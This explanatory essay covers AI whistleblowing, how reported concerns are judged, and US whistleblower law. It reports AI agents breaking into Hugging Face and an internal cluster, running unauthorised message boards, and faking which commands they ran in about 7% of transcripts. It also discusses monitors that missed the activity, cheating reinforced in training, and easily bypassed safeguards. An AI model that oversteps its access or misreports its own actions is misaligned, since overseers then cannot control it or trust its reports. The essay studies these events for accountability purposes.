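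The human experts also made mistakes. METR thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of the agents' project, and learned only on its third visit that it was an agent's name. Some of the record was also false, because in about 7% of the transcripts agents had made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another, although METR found only small, obvious trials of this trick.

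Readers can understand a few of the lines without an expert. One agent wrote about the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized." An employee could leak that sentence, and any newspaper could print it. OpenAI could then reply that it was one line out of millions, and readers could not tell whether it was typical.

Training choices and safeguards are even harder for an outsider to judge. OpenAI found that complicated cheating had become more common during one training run and that the training had reinforced it. This may have made the model more likely to cheat in the hacking test. To check that explanation, an outsider would need the training records, people who understand them, and probably the model itself.

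### Harm without an outside victim

Hugging Face could raise the alarm because somebody had broken into its servers. Much of what the agents did had no victim outside OpenAI. Their first message board, in May, was inside the company, as was the software store they overloaded until it stopped working on 4 July. Between 13 and 19 July they broke into OpenAI's internal network again and took full control of a research cluster. Outsiders had lost nothing, so they had no reason to complain, and no American law required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind.

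The same is true of the tester worried about biological weapons. If she is right and the company releases the model anyway, it will be too late to prevent the harm by the time the first outside victim appears. Until then, the public can learn of the danger only from the company, an evaluator it has let in, or someone like her.

Even an outside victim may not notice. DseWiki had so few active users that thousands of strange edits went unreported until late August.

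### Can safety reports and outside evaluators do the job instead?

AI developers now publish much about their failures and have begun to give outside evaluators access, so perhaps the public depends less on whistleblowers than it did when Katyal and Bloch-Wehba were writing. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack was 37 pages long and METR and Redwood's was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In September OpenAI released a framework for disclosing its models' misbehaviour and six incident reports, and Anthropic said it would let evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices.

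Evaluators are in the strongest position when they run the tests themselves. One of the incidents that OpenAI later disclosed happened while the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of OpenAI's models. The institute therefore did not have to wait for OpenAI to tell it what had happened, and it published its own account.

In the three main incidents, though, safety reports and invited evaluators mostly came too late. METR arrived after Hugging Face had gone public about the attack. OpenAI itself announced that its agents had used the SEC and census sites, but by then outsiders were already reporting other cases. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of anything similar, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says it refused to answer.

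METR even had a clue to the wiki, because several OpenAI researchers had told it that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR mentioned this in a footnote on 26 August, nine days before the Reuters story, but under its agreement with OpenAI it could not investigate whether there was a wider pattern.

Whistleblowers did not break these stories either. Hugging Face announced its own breach, and outside researchers found the wiki and many of the government sites. The employees who spoke to Reuters did reveal that people at OpenAI had already known about the wiki, which no web search could have shown. Transluce's methods also depend on agents leaving traces on the public internet, and an incident that stays on the company's own computers may leave none.

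Evaluators also depend on the company's goodwill. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argue that under voluntary rules a company shares only what it wants to. They help whistleblowers speak out, so they are hardly neutral, but the limits on METR's investigation support their argument. So does OpenAI's dismissal of METR's technical contact for allegedly mishandling confidential information, an allegation he disputes.

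A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report wants investigators to have the same kind of access as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. If companies won't agree, the commenter wants the law to require this access after serious incidents. Such access would remove the restrictions that METR worked under. But investigators would first need somebody to tell them about an incident inside an AI developer, because it is easier to hide than a plane crash.

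## How can anyone tell whether a reported concern is serious?

An employee of an AI developer who sees something worrying has to decide whether it is serious before she can persuade anyone else. AIWI surveyed staff at the leading AI companies, and about half of the respondents had low confidence in their ability to judge risks. One worried about turning minor issues into major crises. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, gave these early results in August 2025 on *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

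Koch also said that 100% of respondents were either "not confident at all" or "not very confident" that the government would understand a report or act on it. Because this figure combines two answers, some respondents may have had a little confidence. It also combines doubt that the government would understand a report with doubt that it would act, though an agency could understand a report and lack the power to act on it. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, went further than Koch when he summarised the result as a unanimous lack of confidence that regulators would even understand. The result is easy to confuse with another unanimous one from AIWI, which says in *Call on AI companies: publish your whistleblowing policies* that every insider it has spoken to wants companies to publish those policies.

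Koch did not say how many people answered the survey. He said 55% of them didn't know about a whistleblowing policy their own company claimed to have, and over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, even though AIWI is one. Those percentages are possible with as few as 11 respondents, but also with 500. The number of respondents matters a lot when a result is unanimous. If 11 people drawn at random from the industry all lacked confidence in the government, as many as 24% of the whole industry could plausibly still be confident. With 100 people, the limit would be about 3%.

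AIWI sent a separate survey link for each company through its own network and directly to staff, and later added a public call, so its respondents were not a random sample. People a whistleblowing charity can reach this way probably worry about AI more than their colleagues do, and they may think worse of regulators.

The survey measured confidence, not accuracy, so it cannot show whether the doubtful half would judge badly. A senior member of one company's safety staff told AIWI that the difficulty of assessing risks was an extremely high barrier to speaking up, while junior staff often rated it lower. Koch suggests this is because junior staff work on well-defined problems while senior staff have to decide which problems matter, though he warns that the difference may only reflect a small sample. If his explanation is right, some people may doubt their judgment because they know the subject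 well.

AIWI has since opened a new survey, developed with Coventry University. AIWI is asking staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta how they evaluate concerns and what stops them from speaking up. To keep out impostors, it includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer. Respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for, so the results will need to give the number of people who answered each one. AIWI promises a report but has posted no results on the survey's page.

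### What evidence would check the concern?

The person who receives a report usually knows less than the person who made it. How much the recipient can check depends on what the report claims.

| Concern | Example | Evidence that would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Past event | The software that watches for misuse was down for three weeks | System logs and the staff on duty |
| Broken promise | The company skipped a test that its safety policy requires | The policy as it stood that day, and the test records |
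| Failed test | A model answers dangerous questions that it should refuse | The same test, run again on the same version of the model |
| Forecast of harm | The next model will break out of its test environment unless the company watches it better | Evidence for each step of the forecast, but no direct check in advance |

A report of a past event is the easiest to confirm. Koch says that one leading company, which he doesn't name, had no monitoring for three to four weeks after a major release because the system had broken. Anyone with access to the logs could confirm that quickly, but they would then have to decide how much it mattered. Koch thought the gap was roughly acceptable with the models of the time, but much less so with later ones.

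Claims that a company broke a promise are harder to assess than they seem because companies revise their policies. Labenz mentions that Anthropic changed its safety policy a couple of days before it launched a major model. He saw nothing necessarily wrong with that, but an investigator needs the version that was in force at the time of the alleged breach. The investigator also has to ask what the promise was for. Skipping a required test of a weak model may break the policy without endangering anyone, and a company whose policy is bad can put people at risk even if it follows the policy fully.

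A failed test is most convincing when the company has said beforehand how the model should behave. Labenz tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in late 2022, before its release. OpenAI gave the testers a version with safety measures and told them it should refuse anything in the prohibited categories. The testers found the measures trivially easy to get round. OpenAI's instructions had settled what counted as failure, but not how much harm the model could do. Anyone who receives a report of such a test needs access to the model and the exact prompts to repeat it, because a small change of wording can change the answer.

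An investigator can assess a forecast of harm by breaking it into smaller claims, although nobody can confirm the forecast itself in advance. The forecast in the table assumes that the company's monitoring misses things, that the model can break out, that it would try, and that it could then reach somebody else's computers. To check these claims, the company could plant a fake violation to see whether anyone responds, test the model's hacking skills, look for attempts in earlier runs and check the network connections. If each claim seems to have a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 6%. That is enough to justify a delay if the harm would be grave, although a busy manager might ignore it.

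Koch expects regulators and other outsiders to receive mostly doubtful cases, because many of the insiders he spoke to believed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would fix a glaring problem themselves. But a company may leave a clear problem unfixed because fixing it would take time.

### Blake Lemoine and the warnings at OpenAI

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing the company's chatbot system LaMDA for hateful language, came to believe that it was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences of its own. Google reviewed his claim and rejected it. Lemoine took it to *The Washington Post* and published an edited transcript of his conversations with LaMDA. Google put him on leave for breaching its confidentiality rules and dismissed him that July.

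Most AI researchers who commented agreed with Google. LaMDA had learned from human writing and conversation, in which people often describe their feelings, so it could talk fluently about feelings whether or not it had any. Lemoine had also told it he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, which invited it to agree. His transcript was genuine, but LaMDA might well have produced the same words even if it wasn't sentient, so the transcript gave very little support to his conclusion.

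Further investigation could not have settled whether LaMDA was sentient, because there was no agreed test for sentience in a machine. The researchers had good grounds to reject Lemoine's evidence, but they did not prove that LaMDA had no experiences.

The warnings at OpenAI were about a much more ordinary problem. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, two employees told top executives by email that they worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They sent the emails months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The *Times* saw the messages. The employees say that OpenAI added no security protocols. OpenAI responded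 that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues, according to The Straits Times, which carried the same article.

OpenAI could have checked this warning when it arrived. Someone could have listed the tests that were running, found out which ones a person or program was watching, and staged a violation to see how long it took anyone to notice. No one could have checked Lemoine's claim this way, and that difference was visible at the time.

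In their reply, as the *Times* reported it, the executives did not dispute that the monitoring was poor. Their reason for going ahead would have applied whether the employees were right or wrong. If they had no other reason, an expert reviewer might not have changed the decision, because the executives put the release date first. But the emails may have contained more than the newspaper reported, and the executives may have had reasons they did not write down.

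Congress seems to have learned of the warnings from the press. In a letter of 29 October, twenty House Democrats complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*.

### How hindsight distorts the comparison

Lemoine seems foolish and the OpenAI employees seem wise partly because we know what happened next. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read accounts of little-known historical episodes. Readers who knew how an episode had ended thought that ending more likely than readers who had the same facts but didn't know the ending. Anyone who reads the OpenAI emails today also knows what happened next.

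After a disaster, journalists also look for earlier warnings. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other emails its executives received that spring about dangers that never materialised. Ignoring this one looks reckless if there were only two others, but the mistake is easier to understand if there were two hundred that sounded just as urgent. Even then, the executives would have needed some way of sorting them.

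A general warning can also seem more precise after an event that it appears to match. "Poor monitoring" would have fitted many possible incidents, and it fits the actual one imperfectly. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents that were using their message board to move through the network. According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. At that point the tool had worked, but people had misjudged what it found. OpenAI wrote in its report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

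OpenAI has since built new monitors. According to Constantin, OpenAI announced on the day of the Democrats' letter that the monitors had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. This is encouraging, but even a monitor that flagged everything would pass that test, because replaying a known breach can't show how often the monitors would raise an alarm on ordinary days.

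Hindsight can make a good warning look bad. If an employee says that a launch has a one in ten chance of causing serious harm, and she is right about the odds, the harm won't occur nine times out of ten. Her managers may then remember her as an alarmist. A fairer way to judge the people who review such reports would be to give them old reports, including many that came to nothing, hide the outcomes, and ask which ones they would have investigated.

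### An illustration: sorting 1,000 reports

Even a fairly good reviewer will raise many false alarms if serious reports are rare. Suppose that an office receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are serious. Its reviewer catches 80% of the serious reports and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. (These numbers are hypothetical.)

| | Serious | Not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
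| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |

Only 40 of the 230 flagged reports, or 17%, are serious. The reviewer judges four out of five reports correctly, but there are 19 times as many harmless reports as serious ones, so mistakes about harmless reports account for the other 190.

Now suppose a better reviewer wrongly flags only 5% of the harmless reports. The false alarms fall from 190 to about 48, and 46% of the flagged reports are serious. Catching more of the serious reports would raise that share much less. A reviewer who caught all 50 but still wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless ones would produce 50 true alarms and 190 false ones, so 21% of the flagged reports would be serious.

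The office could instead hire a second reviewer, no better than the first, to recheck the 230 flagged reports. If the two make their mistakes independently, the second reviewer will keep 32 of the serious reports and 38 of the others. The share of remaining reports that are serious is 46%, the same as with the better reviewer, but the office will have missed 18 serious reports instead of 10. Two people with the same training would probably make some of the same mistakes, which would make the second review less useful.

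The share of serious reports can change as well. Debevoise expects the rapid spread of AI, combined with distrust of it, to bring more AI-related whistleblowing. The firm cites a Pew survey in which only 17% of the American public thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next two decades. Suppose another 1,000 reports arrive and none is serious. The original reviewer would then flag 390 reports that aren't serious along with the same 40 that are, so only 9% of the flagged reports would be serious. But new reports might also be better than the old ones, particularly if stronger legal protection encourages cautious people to come forward.

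A flagged report with a 17% chance of being serious can still be worth checking. If each check takes a week, an office will spend about five weeks on false alarms for every serious case it finds, which is worthwhile if the danger is a model that helps people make biological weapons. A manager who dismissed all 1,000 reports would be right about 95% of them but would miss all 50 serious ones.

Nobody outside the companies has the figures for this calculation. AIWI's *AI Companies* compared OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, and found that none of them published how many internal reports it received or what became of them. Even those figures would show only what the companies' own reviewers decided, not how many serious reports those reviewers missed.

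### Who has the full picture?

An employer can fairly object that a worried employee may not know that another team has already found the problem, or that the company will fix it before release. Whistleblower laws often protect a reasonable belief even if it is mistaken, but whoever receives the report still has to find out whether it is true.

Labenz, for example, tested GPT-4 with about two dozen other people. After the safety version failed, he asked OpenAI whether it had a launch date or a standard that its safeguards had to meet first. OpenAI would not tell him. He consulted friends who worked on AI safety, and they agreed that it sounded concerning. One suggested that he go to OpenAI's board, and he did. The board member he spoke to was confident of getting access to GPT-4, which suggested to Labenz that the board didn't know much about it. OpenAI then removed him from the testing programme,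 saying he had talked to outsiders.

A few weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Labenz saw that the company had better safeguards than the ones he had tested and was trying them out on a weaker model before it released GPT-4. He now thinks OpenAI's refusal to answer made things look far worse than they were.

The employer's objection was correct in this case, because Labenz lacked context that would have reassured him. But OpenAI had that context and chose not to share it with him. It had some reason not to, since launch plans are commercially sensitive and Labenz was an outside volunteer. Still, it could have shared the context with the board member, who could then have told Labenz that someone had looked into the matter.

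Employees may not know much more than volunteers. Labenz relays a former OpenAI employee's account that he often could not tell the person sitting next to him what he was working on. A company that divides up its information like this will get more mistaken reports, and it can't reasonably blame employees for all of them. It will probably also miss some real dangers, because each person sees only one piece of the problem.

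A recipient should therefore treat "she lacks the wider context" as a claim that needs evidence like any other. If a safeguard exists, the company can demonstrate it, and if another team is fixing the problem, there should be a dated record of the work.

### Where could better judgement come from?

An employee can ask an outside expert before she reports anything. AIWI, then called OAISIS, set up a service for this in December 2024 and described it in *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024). The employee writes through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from, and need not give her name or her employer's. She asks a question that contains no confidential information. AIWI's staff help her sharpen it, agree with her on suitable independent experts, and pass the answers back. She then decides what to do. If she still thinks there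 is a problem, AIWI can put her in touch with a lawyer who works for free. Where the law allows, the experts can help the lawyer understand the technical side.

A service like this can prevent some false alarms. It also gives employees an alternative to asking friends, which has become risky. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that safety staff rely on close collaboration with outside experts to work out how to address risks. OpenAI had just dismissed all three, including METR's technical contact, reportedly after it found disappearing messages in their chats with a researcher at another safety organisation. They deny sharing anything confidential.

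The service is limited because the details that matter are often secret. The tester worried about biological weapons could ask the expert what sort of help would make a real difference to an amateur. But she could not show the expert the model's answer, so the expert could not say whether it gave that sort of help. She would also have to make her question specific enough to get a useful reply, but not so specific that her employer might recognise it.

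Labenz, who has given money to AIWI, believes he would have used the service in 2022 and might have stayed on better terms with OpenAI as a result. That seems plausible, but he would probably have been just as worried, because no independent expert could have told him about OpenAI's unreleased safeguards.

A government agency with technical staff could get further if it had the power to demand documents and run tests. To illustrate the current difficulty, Koch imagines an interpretability researcher (someone who studies what goes on inside a model) trying to explain a half-understood problem to a state attorney general. He wants the agencies that receive reports to be able to investigate, consult outside experts and act quickly. In 2025 he argued that the European Union should have one well-equipped office, because separate offices in each member state had struggled even with accounting fraud.

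The case for a single office is stronger for AI than for accounting, because few people can judge reports about AI, and most of those who can either work for the AI companies or depend on access to those companies. An agency could hire some of these experts and borrow others, but it would have to check whether a borrowed expert had worked for the developer named in the report or hoped to. It would also need enough staff to investigate the reports it flags. In the illustration, if it could investigate only 50 of the 230 flagged reports, chosen at random, it would reach about nine of the 40 serious ones.

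Expert investigators inside the company have the easiest access to the model, the records and the people who made the decisions. They can also examine confidential information without a legal dispute. AIWI lists investigators' ability to evaluate technical reports as one of the things that distinguish a strong whistleblowing policy from a weak one. An investigator from the compliance office may be good at interviewing people about harassment or fraud but unable to interpret a test score.

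An expert investigator may still have a conflict of interest. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's internal channels run through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute. Technical investigators may have similar conflicts if they built the system, hold shares in the company or report to the executive who set the launch date.

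A company could reduce these conflicts by having its investigators write down their reasons and letting an outside evaluator check a random sample of the reports they dismissed. The sample would have to be large. In the illustration, the 770 reports that the reviewer didn't flag include only ten serious ones, so an evaluator who reopened 77 of them would expect to find one and have roughly a one in three chance of finding none.

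## Is a danger reportable in the United States when no law has been broken?

American whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of lawbreaking, so an employee who reports a serious danger may have no legal protection, even if she has good evidence. New York and Illinois, however, protect most workers who report a serious danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. California gives that protection only to some AI safety staff, and only for a few kinds of catastrophe.

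The gap matters less at an ordinary technology company. An engineer who reports that her employer has lied to investors or broken a privacy promise is usually describing a violation of some law, even if no whistleblower statute covers it. But an AI developer that releases a model its own testers consider dangerous may break no rule.

The law has lagged behind new technology before. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, give the example of Napster, a file-sharing service founded in 1999. Its legality was unclear at first, and by the time courts had settled the question, new services were using slightly different technology. Lower courts held that these services were legal, but the Supreme Court reversed those rulings in 2005. Before the reversal, an employee who reported one of these services could not have known whether she was reporting a violation.

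### Federal law and California's general statute

No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries and subjects, and LawAI lists several of them. The Food Safety Modernization Act covers companies that make or transport food, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act protects workers who complain to the workplace safety agency. A few of these laws cover dangers as well as violations; railway workers, for example, can report hazardous conditions.

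The Whistleblower Protection Act also covers federal employees' reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A government scientist who tests an AI model may therefore have more protection than a tester at the company that developed it. Bills pending in Congress would change this.

California's main whistleblower protection is section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, which covers employees in every industry. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, it protects an employee who reports to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. She must have reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of law. She is protected even if that belief is wrong, but not if she reports a danger, however grave, that she has no reasonable cause to believe is illegal.

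California's courts let employees sue over a dismissal that violates an important public policy, which may fill part of the gap. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, thinks this gives AI workers significant rights. LawAI is more cautious, because even a lawyer often cannot predict how a court will apply the doctrine, which makes it a poor basis for deciding whether to risk a job.

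### New York and Illinois

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects workers who report violations of law or dangers that break no law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). To be protected when reporting a danger, a worker must reasonably believe that her employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". She may tell a supervisor or almost any public body, including a legislature, a regulator or the police.

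Before an employee goes to a public body, she must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem. The statute has five exceptions. For example, she can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and won't act.

If the company retaliates against a whistleblower, she has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order reinstatement, lost pay and a civil penalty of up to $10,000, plus punitive damages for wilful or malicious retaliation. It can also make her pay the company's legal fees if her claim had no basis in law or fact.

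Illinois's *Whistleblower Act* is easier to satisfy. The worker needs a good-faith belief in the danger and can report it directly to a government agency, as well as to a supervisor, an officer or a board member. A court can reinstate her with back pay and award her up to $20,000 more. The state's Attorney General can also investigate and sue.

The requirement that a danger be "substantial and specific" could still leave some reports about AI unprotected. Bullock and Arnold expect that a federal bill with the same wording would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. A failed test of a model already on sale is much more specific than a fear about what the next model might do.

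Law firms disagree about whether New York protects AI whistleblowers, mostly because they are writing about its new AI law, the RAISE Act, rather than section 740. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes New York as having no whistleblower provisions, and DLA Piper (2026) also treats them as a difference between the California and New York AI laws. But Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists whistleblower protections among the requirements of the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

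New York protects far more people who report dangers than California does. Crowell & Moring is probably wrong about the RAISE Act, but it would be a bigger mistake to read Davis Wright Tremaine's remark as a description of New York law as a whole.

### What California's SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a general AI model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties. Some older commentary describes a draft of the bill. For example, LawAI's guide gives a threshold of 100 casualties and praises the bill for covering contractors, but the enacted law sets the threshold at 50 and does not cover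 contractors.

SB 53's protection for reports of danger applies only to a "covered employee", someone whose job is to judge or deal with the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. A later analysis by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, finds the definition unclear. It could cover only the people on the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks, or it could cover anyone who works on information security, because a theft of model weights that causes loss of property is also a critical safety incident.

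The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of these things:

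- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the billion dollars. The list also leaves out some obvious dangers. LawAI imagines a model that gives extremely effective guidance on using conventional explosives in terrorist attacks. Neither the draft nor the enacted law covers this, because the weapon is not a kind the list includes and a human would carry out the attack.

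A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. This probably makes little difference, since the federal Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway. It is less clear whether a member of Congress would count as one. The list omits journalists and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports.

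SB 53 may help more people through the new duties it gives companies. A large frontier developer must now publish a safety policy and comply with it. Ignoring its own policy may once have been legal, but now it risks a penalty of up to $1 million. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

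Breaching these duties violates the law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach, whether or not she works on safety. She can report it to any government agency. But the company writes the policy, and a vague policy is hard to breach. The company can also change the policy as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in them. An employee can use this channel if she acts in good faith, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, someone with an honest but poorly grounded concern could use the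 channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her.

An employee who sues successfully can recover her lawyers' fees. While the case continues, the court can order the company to stop retaliating, and an appeal does not suspend the order. SB 53 also shifts part of the burden of proof to the company. Luskin objects that the law does not explicitly provide for back pay or damages. The institute thinks the employee could claim damages, since SB 53 adds to the remedies in existing law. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

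It may be unclear which companies SB 53 covers. In January 2026 the institute counted only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Newer models have probably brought other companies under the law, but if a company does not publish how much computing power it uses, its staff may not know whether the law applies to them. There is also little evidence yet of how the law works in practice. The Attorney General must publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year, starting in January 2027.

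The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53. Both laws require an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes these as going beyond California's approach. The Illinois Act adds a right to report to the state's emergency management agency. It leaves out California's rules on injunctions, lawyers' fees and burden of proof, and creates no right to sue. An employee in Illinois would have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which already covers more people and more kinds of danger.

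### The late amendments

Winshell's investigation for the San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or officer. In early September 2025, days before the final vote, an amendment narrowed this to employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. A spokesman for Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said the changes came from discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to the Public Press's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details.

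Some early supporters were unhappy with the narrowing. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called it concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy complained that an employee would need a crystal ball to show how much damage a risk would cause.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrow version. He told the newspaper that if too many people qualified, many more might use the protections unfairly against companies. He also said Encode took seriously the developers' wish to protect their trade secrets. The institute adds that safety staff are probably best placed to judge a risk, so limiting protection to them should produce better-informed reports. Anthropic supported the bill, while the trade group TechNet opposed it unless the legislature amended it further, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection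 Committee.

The trade-secret argument does not justify much of the narrowing. SB 53 protects only reports made to the government or within the company, and it exempts employees' reports from public records requests. An employee who gave secrets to a rival would have no protection under either version. The worry about poor reports is more reasonable, since too many of them could cause serious ones to be missed. But it is a weak reason to exclude contractors, because developers often use contractors for safety testing.

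Critics also overstate their case. The newspaper's comparison table wrongly lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" in the statute do require actual harm, but that term determines which employees qualify. An employee who qualifies can report a risk if she has reasonable cause to believe it exists, and she doesn't need proof. But Rosenberg is right that she has to estimate how many people might be hurt, which is very hard with a new technology.

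Before SB 53, New York and Illinois already protected reports about safety practices that might not be illegal, and California did so for health care. Wiener said SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect such reports.

### Contractors, annotators, visa holders and workers abroad

CSU Dominguez Hills' *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice for university staff, explains that California's Labor Code defines an employee as "any person employed by an employer". This leaves out genuine freelancers, although the institute thinks a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract could argue that she is an employee.

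New York's section 740 covers former employees and individual contractors who are not themselves employers. Illinois excludes a worker from its definition of employee only if she is free from the company's control, works outside its usual business or away from all its premises, and has an independent trade or business. Under the Illinois test, a freelance tester who works from home for several clients, in her own way, might have no protection, but one who follows the company's instructions at its office would probably be protected.

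Data annotators label examples or rate a model's answers so that the developer can train on them. They are unlikely to be covered employees under SB 53, because they don't normally assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois protect reports about the employer's own activities, but many annotators work for outsourcing firms, where the danger comes from the employer's client.

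Section 1102.5 also covers reports of violations by someone other than the employer, so it may stop an outsourcing firm in California from punishing an annotator who reports that the developer broke the law. Probably none of these statutes would stop the developer from asking the firm to take her off the project. Staff at METR and other outside evaluators have much the same problem, and SB 53 does not protect them.

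None of these statutes excludes workers because of their immigration status. New York and Illinois also count an employer's threat to report the immigration status of a worker or her family to the authorities as retaliation. But an engineer whose visa depends on her job may have to leave the country after a dismissal, long before a court can reinstate her. A temporary order that kept her in the job would help her more than damages two years later.

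Workers abroad mostly have to rely on local law. According to the institute, California's whistleblower law applies only to people whose employment contract is under California law. A researcher in Paris who works for a Californian developer would therefore rely on the European rules. An annotator in Kenya could not use SB 53 even if she worked on the same model as a covered employee in San Francisco.

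### A model that helps with cyberattacks

In a case adapted from Bullock and Arnold, a large frontier developer tests a new model and finds that, with a little coaxing, it gives users substantial help with cyberattacks that could shut down hospitals and cause more than $1 billion in damage. The company releases the model anyway, with safeguards that its testers can easily bypass. The company makes no false statement, and its safety policy allows the release. An employee who evaluates models for catastrophic risks tells a state agency, and the company fires her for it.

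The danger is realistic. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

No federal statute clearly protects her. The table shows whether each state's law would protect her if she worked there, and how the answer changes with the facts.

| | California, section 1102.5 | California, SB 53 | New York, section 740 | Illinois, Whistleblower Act |
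|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, usually after telling a supervisor | Yes |
| The company also makes a false public statement | Yes, if the statement broke a law | Yes, if it broke SB 53 and she told the Attorney General | Yes | Yes |
| The expected harm is smaller | Probably not | No | Yes, if it still threatens health or safety | Yes, if it still threatens health or safety |
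| She is a contractor | No | No | Yes, if she is an individual with no employees | Depends on how she works |

In the original case, section 1102.5 does not protect her because the release breaks no obvious law. Bullock and Arnold think an enterprising prosecutor might find a crime to charge after a disaster, since some American criminal laws are very broad. She could argue that this possibility gave her reasonable cause to suspect a violation, but relying on that argument would be a considerable risk.

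SB 53 does not protect her either. The model gives expert-level help, but SB 53 covers such help only if it is for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the institute concludes that an attack directed by a human is outside the law however large it is. Her lawyer might argue that a user who types one instruction and leaves the model to work all night is not overseeing it. If the tests had shown the same level of help with a biological weapon, SB 53 would probably protect her, provided she reported it to the Attorney General and not the Office of Emergency Services.

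In New York she should normally have told a supervisor first. But if her managers had seen the test results and released the model anyway, she could reasonably believe that they knew about the danger and would not act. In Illinois she could go straight to the agency.

Suppose the company falsely announces that its tests found no serious risk of cyberattacks. SB 53 bans false statements about "catastrophic risk", but if attacks directed by humans fall outside that term, the ban may not cover a lie about them. The employee has a better case if the company also lied about following its safety policy, which SB 53 forbids separately, or misled investors, which securities law forbids. Section 1102.5 would then protect her report to any government agency. She would only need to prove that she had reasonable cause to believe the company had lied.

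Suppose instead that the likely attack would hit one hospital, endanger ten patients and cost $20 million. SB 53 would not protect her even if the model acted alone. New York and Illinois set no minimum number of victims, and the institute notes that New York's law covers significant harm to a single person. If the attack could only steal money, though, she might have trouble showing a danger to health or safety.

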